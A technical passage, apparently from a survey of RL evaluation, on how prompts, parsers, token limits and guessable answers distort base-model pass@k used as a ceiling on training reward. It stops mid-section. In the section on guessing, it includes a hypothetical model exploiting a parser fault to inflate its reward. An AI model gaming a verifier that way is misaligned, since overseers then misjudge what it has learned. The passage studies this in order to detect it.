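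Published baselines have the same weakness. In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning. Most reported a much lower score for the starting model than Qwen's own releases or a standardized evaluation did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly evaluated base model. They suggest causes including answer formats, parsers, temperature, output limits and the lack of worked examples, though some of these are guesses about undocumented settings. They also acknowledge that comparing a trained model without worked examples to a base model with them isn't fully fair.

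#### Whether to include worked examples

Developers often put a few worked examples in a base model's prompt (few-shot prompting). Yue and colleagues left these out because they might affect the model's reasoning as well as its answer format. They used the prompt from the training run or the benchmark's default prompt instead. They acknowledge that base models prompted this way often write unformatted or nonsensical responses, but found that with enough samples the models still produced correctly formatted solutions to complex problems.

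This choice suits a comparison between two models. It also suits a ceiling meant to show what a run can discover, since the run starts from the training prompt. But a sample size that is large enough for some problems may be far too small for others. If a model formats one answer in twenty correctly, a problem it solves once in 200 tries produces an accepted rollout only once in 4,000. After the run has taught the model the format on easier problems, the same problem produces one every 200 tries. A zero-shot ceiling therefore understates what the run can honestly reach.

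Few-shot prompts have the opposite problem, because an example can demonstrate a useful method along with the format. A higher score with examples is evidence that the model can use the method, but not that it would have found it unaided. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, points out that it is unclear whether a base model's output is even a genuine attempt at a correct answer. No single prompt settles this, which is a reason to measure pass@k with more than one.

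### Answers that the parser misses

The same rollouts can give very different scores under different answer extractors. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored outputs from base models and their trained versions twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with a single extractor that also reads answers stated in the text. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain from training Qwen2.5-7B was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxed answers and 9.8 points with the broader extractor on the same outputs. The 20.8-point difference came from answers that the base model had given in plain text, which the box-only extractor missed.

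Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from better answer formatting. When language models read the responses in place of the extractor, the share was 77%. Explicitly asking for a boxed answer lowered the share only from 82% to 79%, because the trained models still complied more often.

Lyu obtained the 82% on multiple-choice questions outside the mathematics on which the models had trained, so it isn't a correction factor for reward ceilings. On free-form mathematics, 96% to 97% of the readable answers from both base and trained models were already in boxes, so the format gain was close to zero. The format gain was also only 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair (95% interval −19% to 20%).

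An unfamiliar format can matter much more, even on the training task. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems that required answers in a particular wrapper. They measured strict accuracy, which counts only correct answers in the wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which counts correct answers in any form. A short run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of outputs with the wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. A further 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then 98.3% of outputs had the wrapper, and strict accuracy was also 40.8%. Training improved the reasoning too, but later and more slowly than the format.

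Du and colleagues also examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong at temperature zero but solved after training. With 64 tries at each, the base model solved all 29. If the base model had been given only one try per problem, training would have seemed to add the ability to solve them.

### What truncation does to the comparison

Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 prompts at three token limits. A truncated rollout with no boxed answer counted as wrong. In the table, a lead is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's.

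| Token limit | Base rollouts truncated | Trained rollouts truncated | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | Visibly at k = 27, but without statistical support |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Yes, with statistical support |

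The conclusion thus depends on the token limit. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens removed more than half of the trained model's lead at pass@1, because the base model had been reaching the lower limit more often. At pass@64 the lead changed by only two points, since most prompts already had at least one rollout that finished within the lower limit.

Truncation sometimes lowers a trained model's pass@k more than its base model's. On 542 coding problems with an 8,000-token limit, two trained models had a higher pass@1 than their base model. A 2,000-token limit cut off 50% of the base model's rollouts and 61% to 82% of the trained models', and both trained models fell significantly behind the base model at every k up to 64.

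#### How much coverage truncation could hide

A low truncation rate can still leave a large uncertainty in pass@k, because the truncated rollouts may belong to prompts with no successes. Yang's sensitivity analysis asks what would happen if each failed, truncated rollout had a chance s of turning out correct, given more room. If a prompt has u such rollouts, the expected estimate is the sum, over j from 0 to u, of

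C(u, j) s^j (1 − s)^(u−j) × [1 − C(n − c − j, k)/C(n, k)]

Each term is the ordinary pass@k estimate with j extra successes, weighted by the probability of getting that many.

On 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the base model truncated 7.8% of its rollouts. Yang's results imply that at s = 0.25, its pass@1 would rise by 1.9 points and its pass@128 by 8.9 points. At s = 1, pass@128 would rise by 9.9 points. The true effect is probably much smaller, since a rollout that has used 32,000 tokens on a hard problem may well fail even with more. The calculation gives a range for the ceiling without new sampling, but finding the true value within that range requires sampling with a longer limit.

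#### A model that doesn't stop

A longer token limit doesn't help if the model never finishes. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78.4% of its rollouts within 8,000 tokens and 76.9% within 32,000, and its pass@1 was 4.3% at both limits. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo projects, failed to finish 3.2% and 2.1% of theirs within 8,000 tokens. Their pass@k was higher than the base model's by 42.1 and 26.2 points at k = 1, and by 29.4 and 38.1 points at k = 128.

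These leads may overstate how much training expanded what the model could solve. Yang attributes the smaller model's result to its failure to stop. The SimpleRL-Zoo recipe produced no such expansion in Qwen2.5-7B, whose base version truncated only 1.9% of rollouts and visibly caught up at about k = 25. Some of the smaller model's lead may still be real, but this comparison can't show how much. A better prompt, or a rule that ends each rollout after its first complete answer, would test the base model more fairly than a larger token budget.

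### Measuring two ceilings

A team can deal with these problems by measuring two ceilings, one with the prompt, answer format and token limit of the training run, and another with settings that help the base model perform well. The first shows what the run can find from its starting point, while the second also allows for improvements in format and length that the model may learn during training.

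1. Measure the matched ceiling with the run's exact prompt, including any system message, and its token limit, stopping rule, verifier and sampling settings.
2. For each rollout, record whether it stopped by itself or reached the limit, whether the parser found an answer, and whether the verifier timed out. Otherwise all of these failures look like wrong answers.
3. Score the saved rollouts again with a parser that also reads answers stated in the text. This needs no new generation. Check a sample by hand, because a more tolerant parser may accept wrong outputs.
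4. On a small random sample of prompts, try the bare question, the model's usual template and a few worked examples, with a longer token limit. Choose one combination and discard these rollouts, as when choosing a temperature.
5. Measure the well-prompted ceiling with that combination and the tolerant parser, using the same training prompts and the same k.
6. Report both ceilings with their truncation rates and extraction rates (the share of rollouts in which the parser found an answer).

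The records can show whether format and length are likely to matter, but they can't replace the trial in step 4, because a poor template may also damage the reasoning in rollouts that end with a properly boxed answer. Lyu recommends reporting the base model's extraction rate in any case, since a team can measure it before training starts.

### Splitting an apparent breach

Lyu's method for splitting a gain in accuracy also works for the amount by which reward exceeds a ceiling. Let R be the training reward and C the matched ceiling, both scored by the training verifier. Let R′ and C′ be the results when the tolerant parser scores the same rollouts. The apparent breach is R − C, and it has two parts:

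- format gain = (R − C) − (R′ − C′)
- the rest = R′ − C′

Suppose the base model puts only 5% of its correct answers in a box, and its training set has this mix of prompts:

| Share of prompts | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of a correct, boxed answer | Pass@256, any form | Pass@256, boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 100.0% | 47.3% |
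| 20% | 0.005 | 0.00025 | 72.3% | 6.2% |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whole set | | | 64.5% | 40.7% |

After training, the model boxes nearly all its answers and its reward is 70.0%, which is 29.3 points above the matched ceiling of 40.7%. With the tolerant parser, the trained model scores 71.0% and the base model's pass@256 is 64.5%, so the gap shrinks to 6.5 points. The other 22.8 points are the format gain.

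The remaining 6.5 points may still include the effects of a poor template or a short token limit, which no parser can correct. Suppose the well-prompted ceiling, measured with worked examples and a longer token limit, is 68.0%. The better prompt and longer limit then account for 3.5 of the 6.5 points, and the other 3.0 could come from new ability, reward hacking or sampling error.

The split is reliable only if the tolerant parser can read both models' outputs about equally well. Lyu used only comparisons in which the extractor could read at least 50% of each model's outputs and the two extraction rates were within 20 points of each other. In a Llama-3.1-8B pilot that failed this test, training had moved the answers to places the extractor didn't read, and the pilot showed a 19-point loss. In a training run, the same fault would lower R′ and hide part of a real breach.

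## How guessable answers inflate pass@k

A verifier can also make the base model look better than it is. Most mathematics verifiers compare only the final answer with the reference, so they accept a correct answer that the model reached by luck or faulty reasoning. Pass@k gives the model k chances to produce such an answer, which makes the estimated ceiling too high.

### The arithmetic of guessing

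The guess rate g is the chance that one rollout hits the accepted answer without solving the problem. If the model can't solve a prompt at all, g takes the place of p in the formula for pass@k, so pass@k from guessing alone is

1 − (1 − g)^k

The table applies this formula to a model that picks at random, with equal chances, from all the possible answers.

| Possible answers | g | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
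|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten options | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 values | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 integers | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

The last row describes AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that ignored the questions and printed random numbers in that range would have a pass@1024 of 64%.

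On many prompts, a model sometimes solves the problem and sometimes guesses. If a rollout has probability s of solving the problem and probability g of guessing the correct answer without solving it, its success probability is s + g, and the measured pass@k is 1 − (1 − s − g)^k. With s = 0.001, g = 0.01 and k = 256, the measured pass@k is 94%, while real solutions alone would give 23%.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a k between 2 and 32, because a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to hit the answer. This range is reasonable for comparing models but less useful for estimating a reward ceiling, where k should be close to the number of rollouts per prompt in the training run. It also doesn't prevent inflation on four-option questions, where random guessing alone gives a pass@k of 0.90 at k = 8.

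### Why real answers are easier to guess

Some numerical answers are more common than others. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten most common answers in the training set of MATH are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. Of the 100 most common, 85% are integers. A model that has read many such problems is likely to favour the same values when it guesses.

If the guesses follow the same distribution as the answers, the average guess rate is the sum of the squares of the answers' frequencies. Suppose half of all problems have one of ten common answers, each equally likely, and the other half have one of 990 rarer ones. The average guess rate is then about 0.025, 25 times the rate for 1,000 equally likely integers. Guessing alone gives a pass@16 of 28% instead of 2%, and a pass@256 of 56% instead of 23%.

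When a task has very few possible answers, guessing alone can produce a high pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems from the OMEGA benchmark whose test answers take only 30 values. Before any reinforcement learning on the task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries per problem. Guessing uniformly among the 30 values would have needed only a few hundred tries per problem to do the same.

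*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a model can raise its guess rate on multiple-choice questions by ruling out weak options. Eliminating two of four options raises g to 0.5 and pass@4 from 68% to 94%. The options can also reveal the answer. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which models answered a considerable number of questions correctly after seeing only the options. Those earlier researchers looked for memorisation but could not fully explain the result.

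Models also tend to repeat the same wrong answer to a question, which reduces how much guessing inflates pass@k. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Two wrong answers to the same question matched 61% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and whether its reasoning mode was on. They would have matched 33% of the time if the models had spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options.

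A model that picks one option 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three still has an average guess rate of 0.25 if the option it prefers is right on a quarter of the questions. But its pass@8 is 57%, compared with 90% for uniform guessing, and its pass@16 is 75%, compared with 99%. By k = 64 the difference is almost gone, because even the options the model rarely picks have come up. The uniform formula can therefore overstate how much guessing raises pass@k on multiple-choice questions when k is small, but it is nearly right at the values of k that most ceilings use.

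### A ceiling too high to raise an alarm

Suppose a training set consists of four-option questions. The base model always solves 40% of them and picks an option at random on the rest. Its expected reward is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55

and its pass@16 is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.994

Suppose that during training the model finds a fault in the parser, which accepts any response that puts all four letters in the answer box. If the model does this in 78% of its attempts at the questions it can't solve, and guesses in the rest, its reward rises to 0.9. That is 35 points more than it would get by solving and guessing, but still 9 points below the ceiling, so comparing the reward with the ceiling doesn't reveal the fault.

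A larger k makes the problem worse. If the run samples 256 rollouts per prompt and the team sets k to match, the ceiling is almost exactly 1, and no reward can exceed it. At k = 4 the ceiling would be 0.81, low enough to flag a reward of 0.9. But k = 4 would also cause false alarms on a set with hard problems that the model solves once in 50 tries.

Pass@k fails as a ceiling on reward when answers are guessable, because using it this way assumes that training could make every rare success reliable. That is plausible when the success comes from a valid method that the model seldom uses, since the method will work again when the model uses it more often. A lucky guess involves no such method, so training can reinforce only the answer itself.

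### When guesses become memorised answers

If training repeats the same prompts, reinforcing the answer alone is enough to raise the reward. On a four-option question, a group of eight random guesses contains both right and wrong letters 90% of the time. GRPO then makes the rewarded letter more likely for that question, so the success rate is higher the next time it appears. The idealized formula in *The Invisible Leash* applies equally to guesses and solutions, and the setting that raises a success probability from 0.1 to 0.5 also raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.25 to 0.75.

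A model can earn a reward of 0.9 on the training questions by memorising answers, without exploiting the parser or learning to solve any more of the questions. On new questions it has no memorised answers and must guess again, so its reward would be about 0.55. Memorising is harder when the answer is one of 1,000 equally likely integers, because the model would guess correctly at least once in 256 rollouts on only 23% of such questions.

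Several experiments show signs of this kind of learning:

- *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models to forecast events and used each question only once, because repeated exposure caused severe overfitting.
- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. For a Llama model on MATH, the training reward followed nearly the same curve however many answers were wrong. Because the model already gave these answers often, they were easier to learn than arbitrary ones.
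- *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a variant that periodically simplifies the weight updates. GRPO earned a much higher training reward but did only marginally better on test problems.

Yue and colleagues' longer GRPO run fits the same pattern, since its later gains were almost entirely on the training prompts. None of these results proves that the models memorized guessed answers, because a model can also overfit by learning a valid solution to one particular problem.

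Learning a specific answer doesn't have to harm the model's other abilities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem, with 1,024 rollouts at every step. The reference answer was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate, and the base model answered 12.8 in only 6.3% of 128 samples. Training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540. Its reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but only after about 1,400 steps.

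#### Guesses that training fails to reinforce

In runs of normal length, many guessed answers never become reliable. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studied prompts that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. Across three small models, between 17% and 30% of these prompts produced some rewarded rollouts during training but still had a success rate below 10% at the end. Guaranteeing one correct rollout in every group of eight did not help.

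GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers much lower on these prompts than on the hard prompts the models did learn. One problem is to find the volume of a solid whose coordinates can't be negative. The model describes the solid as a flat square with two corners at negative coordinates, finds an area of 256, multiplies it by 1/8 without explanation and gets 32, the correct answer. When Chen, He and Zhao continued training, the reward on some of these prompts rose sharply while performance on validation problems fell. Memorisation would produce this combination, though they did not test for it directly.

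Pass@k counts a prompt with a guessable answer as solved if even one rollout reaches that answer. If training stops before the model memorises the answer, the prompt adds almost nothing to the reward. Once the model has memorised it, the reward rises, but the model is no better at solving problems. In both cases, the ceiling overstates what the model could learn to solve.

### Comparing a model with a list of common answers

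Yona and colleagues measured how much coverage guessing could explain. They used 128 MATH problems and up to 1,000 answers per problem from each of several Llama, Gemma and Pythia models, and compared three ways of making k attempts:

- **Model sampling** takes k answers from the model and gives ordinary pass@k.
- **Answer enumeration** ignores the question and submits the k most common answers in the training set. Its coverage is the share of test problems whose answer is on that list.
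- **The mixture** takes a few answers from the model, usually ten or fewer, and fills the remaining attempts from the list.

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at k = 1,000, model sampling covered 97% of the competition problems and the mixture with ten model answers covered 91%. Enumeration, which submitted a fixed list of 1,000 answers without reading the questions, covered 73%. For the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, model sampling covered 94% and the mixture covered 87% at k = 1,000, and both covered 83% at k = 100.

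They also defined normalized coverage, which measures how much of the room above enumeration a model fills:

(model coverage − enumeration coverage) ÷ (1 − enumeration coverage)

A value of 1 means the model covers every problem, 0 means it does no better than the list, and a negative value means it does worse. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama at k = 1,000, the value is (0.97 − 0.73)/0.27, or 0.89. All the Pythia models, an older family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had negative values, even though their ordinary coverage rose steadily with k.

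Yona and colleagues read ten responses in which the largest Pythia model reached the correct answer, and found errors in the reasoning of nine. In one of the nine, the model had to work out how far a cyclist rode. It wrote 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and was marked correct because the correct answer was 5 miles.

On Entity Questions, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, enumeration overtook the Gemini and Gemma models at large k. Some of the question types have very few possible answers. For example, the training questions about which position a sports player plays have only 52 different answers.

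These comparisons limit what high coverage can prove, but they do not show that the models were guessing. Enumeration never repeats an answer, while a model often does, so k attempts from the list usually cover more distinct answers than k samples. The mixture's 91% shows that ten samples and a list could have solved most of the problems that 1,000 samples solved, but not how the model reached its own answers on those problems.

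### Checking the reasoning by hand

Yue and colleagues recognized that guessing could undermine their comparison of base and trained models, so they read each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. These were problems with an accuracy above zero but below 5%, where lucky guesses should matter most. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct chain of reasoning. For the trained model, 23 of 25 did.

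The AIME24 check first excluded problems that were easy to guess. It dropped any problem that Qwen2.5-7B, answering many times without reasoning, got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, which cut the set from 30 problems to 18. Of the seven hard problems that the base model then solved, one was set aside as ambiguous, and five of the other six had valid reasoning. The trained model had valid reasoning for four of six. On mathematics problems with images, after multiple-choice questions were removed, both models had at least one valid chain of reasoning for seven of eight problems.

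This is good evidence that much of the base models' coverage was real, but the AIME24 result excludes the 12 problems where guessing was most likely. A reward ceiling normally includes such problems. Six problems are also too few to estimate a rate precisely.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also had people read responses with correct final answers. Flawed reasoning was more common on harder benchmarks, and more common in general-purpose models than in models specialized for mathematics. It was also substantially more common among the successes that pass@k counts than among responses chosen by a separate scoring model. The reviewers counted skipped steps as flaws, so their rates include some answers that were not guesses.

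A stricter automatic check can also have a large effect on pass@k. On a scheduling task, *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) required both the right final answer and the exact sequence of chosen activities. Under that check, the base model's pass@256 was 0.14, compared with 0.64 for the trained model.

### Why the findings differ

The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Yona and colleagues judged individual rollouts, while Yue and colleagues checked whether each problem had at least one valid rollout. If half of all accepted rollouts are valid, a problem with five accepted rollouts has a 97% chance of having at least one valid one. If only a tenth are valid, the chance is 41%. Coverage depends on having at least one valid rollout, so the second measure is better suited to estimating a ceiling.

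The share of accepted rollouts that really solve a problem is s/(s + g). The table shows illustrative cases at k = 256.

| Case | s | g | Accepted rollouts that are real solutions | Measured pass@256 | Pass@256 from real solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, unusual number | 0.02 | 0.001 | 95% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Weak model, unusual number | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9% | 24.6% | 2.5% |
| Weak model, common number | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 100.0% | 2.5% |
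| Weak model, code with many tests | 0.0001 | near 0 | nearly 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A model that is better at the task, even a smaller one, has a higher s, so most of its successes are real even on hard problems. In the manual checks by Wang, Yang and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower rate of flawed reasoning on AIME than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. An earlier check cited by Yona and colleagues found valid reasoning in over 90% of 105 correct GSM8K responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with one in ten for Pythia on the harder MATH problems.

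The answer format sets g, and the effect of both on pass@k depends on k. At k = 8, a prompt with a success probability of 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of counting as solved. At k = 10,000 it is almost certain to count as solved, and if the answer is a short number, most of that 0.001 may come from guessing. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one try and 57% with 10,000. Most of that increase is probably luck, since the Pythia models did worse than enumeration at up to 1,000 tries in the later comparison.

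### Code is much harder to guess

To solve a programming task by guessing, a model has to write a complete program that gives the right output on every test. Suppose each test expects a yes or a no, and a faulty program gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It has a 12.5% chance of passing three tests, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20. When the expected outputs are long numbers or lists, even a few tests are hard to pass by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore treat pass@k on code as a reliable measure without checking the reasoning by hand.

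In *Large Language Monkeys*, every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests with 10,000 tries per problem, including the one that reached 57% on MATH. Gemma-2B, a small but more capable model, rose from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. Random guessing probably doesn't explain that rise, though tests that miss bugs can still accept wrong programs.

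## Separating real solutions from lucky guesses and verifier errors

A team can keep lucky guesses out of a reward ceiling by making the tasks harder to guess or by applying a stricter standard to the base model's rollouts. Every remedy has drawbacks, and some discard real solutions along with the guesses.

### Changing the task

A multiple-choice question can be made open-ended if it still makes sense and has only one right answer without its options. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, converted 166 mathematics questions from Portuguese national exams this way, and two native speakers checked both conditions for each question. A parser can still mark numerical answers, but answers in words usually need a language model to compare them with the reference, and that model also makes mistakes. If pass@k is estimated on the open-ended questions,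 the training run has to use them too, because the estimated ceiling doesn't apply to reward on the multiple-choice versions.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) keeps the options but makes the answers harder to guess. Its method, answer pooling, merges the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one shuffled list. The model must then assign a different option to each question. Five four-option questions give a list of 20, so a random guess at one question is right 1/20 of the time instead of 1/4. The chance of guessing all five is 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for five separate questions.

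The effect on a ceiling depends on what earns the reward. The table shows pass@k from random guessing alone:

| The model earns reward for | Guess rate | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One four-option question | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One question in a pool of 20 options | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Five separate four-option questions, all correct | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Five pooled questions, all correct | 0.0000005 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

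At k = 256, pooling questions helps only if the model must answer every question in the group correctly, which makes success much rarer. When Eltahir and colleagues increased the group size from three to six questions on QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%.

These guess rates also assume that the model can't tell which options belong to which question. If it can, it only has to guess among four options. Grouping questions about the same text makes it harder to match options to questions. When Eltahir and colleagues instead mixed questions from different passages on RACE, another reading benchmark, models regained on average a third of the accuracy they had lost to pooling.

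Pooling lowered the accuracy of all 18 models tested. On QuALITY, the loss ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that weaker models get much of their multiple-choice score by ruling out poor options. The method needs no new questions, but an option from one question sometimes also answers another. To find such cases, Eltahir and colleagues had three models search each pool and flagged a question if two of them named a second valid answer.

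### Requiring more successes than guessing explains

If the tasks stay as they are, a team can test whether each prompt has more accepted rollouts than luck would produce. When a model only guesses, the number of successes in n rollouts averages n × g, and the chance of c or more is

sum over i from c to n of C(n, i) g^i (1 − g)^(n−i)

The prompt counts as solved only if this chance is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

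Suppose the answer is one of 1,000 equally likely integers and n = 256. One success is weak evidence of a real solution, but guessing produces two or more only 2.8% of the time, so the threshold is two. For a four-option question with n = 64, guessing produces 16 successes on average. The chance of 22 or more is 6.0% and the chance of 23 or more is 3.4%, so the threshold is 23.

If a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions, with 64 rollouts each, about 34 questions will reach the threshold of 23 successes by chance. The threshold would have to be 31, nearly half the rollouts, to keep the chance of even one false pass below 5%. Estimating a ceiling doesn't require such a strict threshold, because 34 false passes add only 3.4 percentage points, whereas ordinary pass@64 would count all 1,000 questions as solved.

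The test also rejects some prompts that the model really solves, but only rarely. Suppose the model solves a four-option question in 10% of rollouts and guesses in the rest. Its success probability is 0.325, and it gets the 23 successes needed to pass only about a third of the time, although 64 rollouts would almost certainly include a real solution. The estimated ceiling is then too low. The test misses fewer real solutions when answers are hard to guess. With 1,000 possible integers and 256 rollouts, a prompt that the model really solves 1% of the time passes the test 77% of the time, and the rollouts include a real solution 92% of the time.

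Underestimating the guess rate g can make the test useless. If the answer is a common number and the true rate is 0.01 instead of 0.001, guessing alone produces two or more successes in 256 rollouts 73% of the time. A team can estimate g better by counting how often the model gives the same answer to other prompts where that answer is wrong.

If the model repeats its guesses, too many guessed questions can pass the test even when the average guess rate is correct. In the earlier example, the model picks a favourite option 80% of the time. If that favourite is right on a quarter of the questions, the model scores about 51 out of 64 on them, so a quarter of all guessed questions pass instead of 3.4%. Shuffling the options before each rollout removes a preference for a particular letter, but not for an option that looks plausible.

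### Requiring reliable success

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of prompts with a success probability of at least τ. In practice, a prompt counts if c/n is at least τ. The binomial test is a version of this with a threshold that depends on g and n. For example, 23 successes in 64 rollouts correspond to τ = 0.36, and two in 256 to τ = 0.008.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

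pass@k = integral from τ = 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ

The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is the slope of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k at p = τ. Integrating it from τ = 0 to a prompt's own p gives that prompt's pass@k. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.012, so a prompt with one lucky success in a hundred tries counts almost as much as one the model always solves.

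The paper reports results, as percentages, on five kinds of OMEGA mathematics problem for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning. The test problems differed in type from the training problems. KL-Cov is a method that keeps the model's output varied during training.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| After GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
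| After KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

On the probability problems, the untrained model did well at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. Much of its pass@k at large k therefore came from prompts it rarely got right.

Cover@τ shows how much of a base model's coverage is fragile, but it makes a poor ceiling. After GRPO, the model's pass@1 was 17.9%, above the untrained model's Cover@0.2 of 14.9%, and KL-Cov's was almost twice as high. Reinforcement learning is supposed to make rare solutions reliable, so a ceiling that leaves out unreliable solutions will cause false alarms. The metric also checks only the final answer, so a wrong method that regularly gives the right number passes at any threshold.

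### Checking the reasoning

A more direct approach is to check the reasoning behind each answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a rollout as a success only if its answer is correct and a language model judge approves its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning before the answer. The estimate uses the subset formula, with c as the number of rollouts that meet both conditions.

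Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, assessed each solution three times. They reported results under three rules, requiring at least one approval, a majority or all three. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as K rose. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

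One of the rejected solutions concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, placed its center on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, and still got the correct answer, 480. If such solutions account for much of a base model's coverage, the ordinary ceiling is too loose.

#### How often judges miss errors

The value of CoT-Pass@K depends on how well the judge detects flawed reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues tested this with 720 correct solutions written by two Qwen3.5 models. They damaged copies of each solution in four ways, then had three judges assess the originals and the copies under the majority rule. The table shows the share each judge approved, including R1-distill, the judge Wen and colleagues used.

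| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout the solution | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the reasoning made no measurable difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a wrong final answer, but approved it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. Their verdicts seem to depend mostly on whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. A lucky guess has the right final answer, so checking for agreement offers little protection when the reasoning ends at that answer.

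Judges may still be useful despite the audit's results, because one wrong number in a sound solution is a subtler fault than mistaking a rhombus for a square, and the judges did reject many solutions from weaker models. Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer models. CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points below pass@64 for the older models and 4.1 points below for the newer ones. A judge may therefore remove some guesses from a weak model's ceiling, but its approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

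Judges can also be too strict. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a weak judge accepted wrong answers more often after reading the reasoning behind them, while a strong judge wrongly switched to rejecting the answer on 14% of samples.

#### How false approvals add up over k tries

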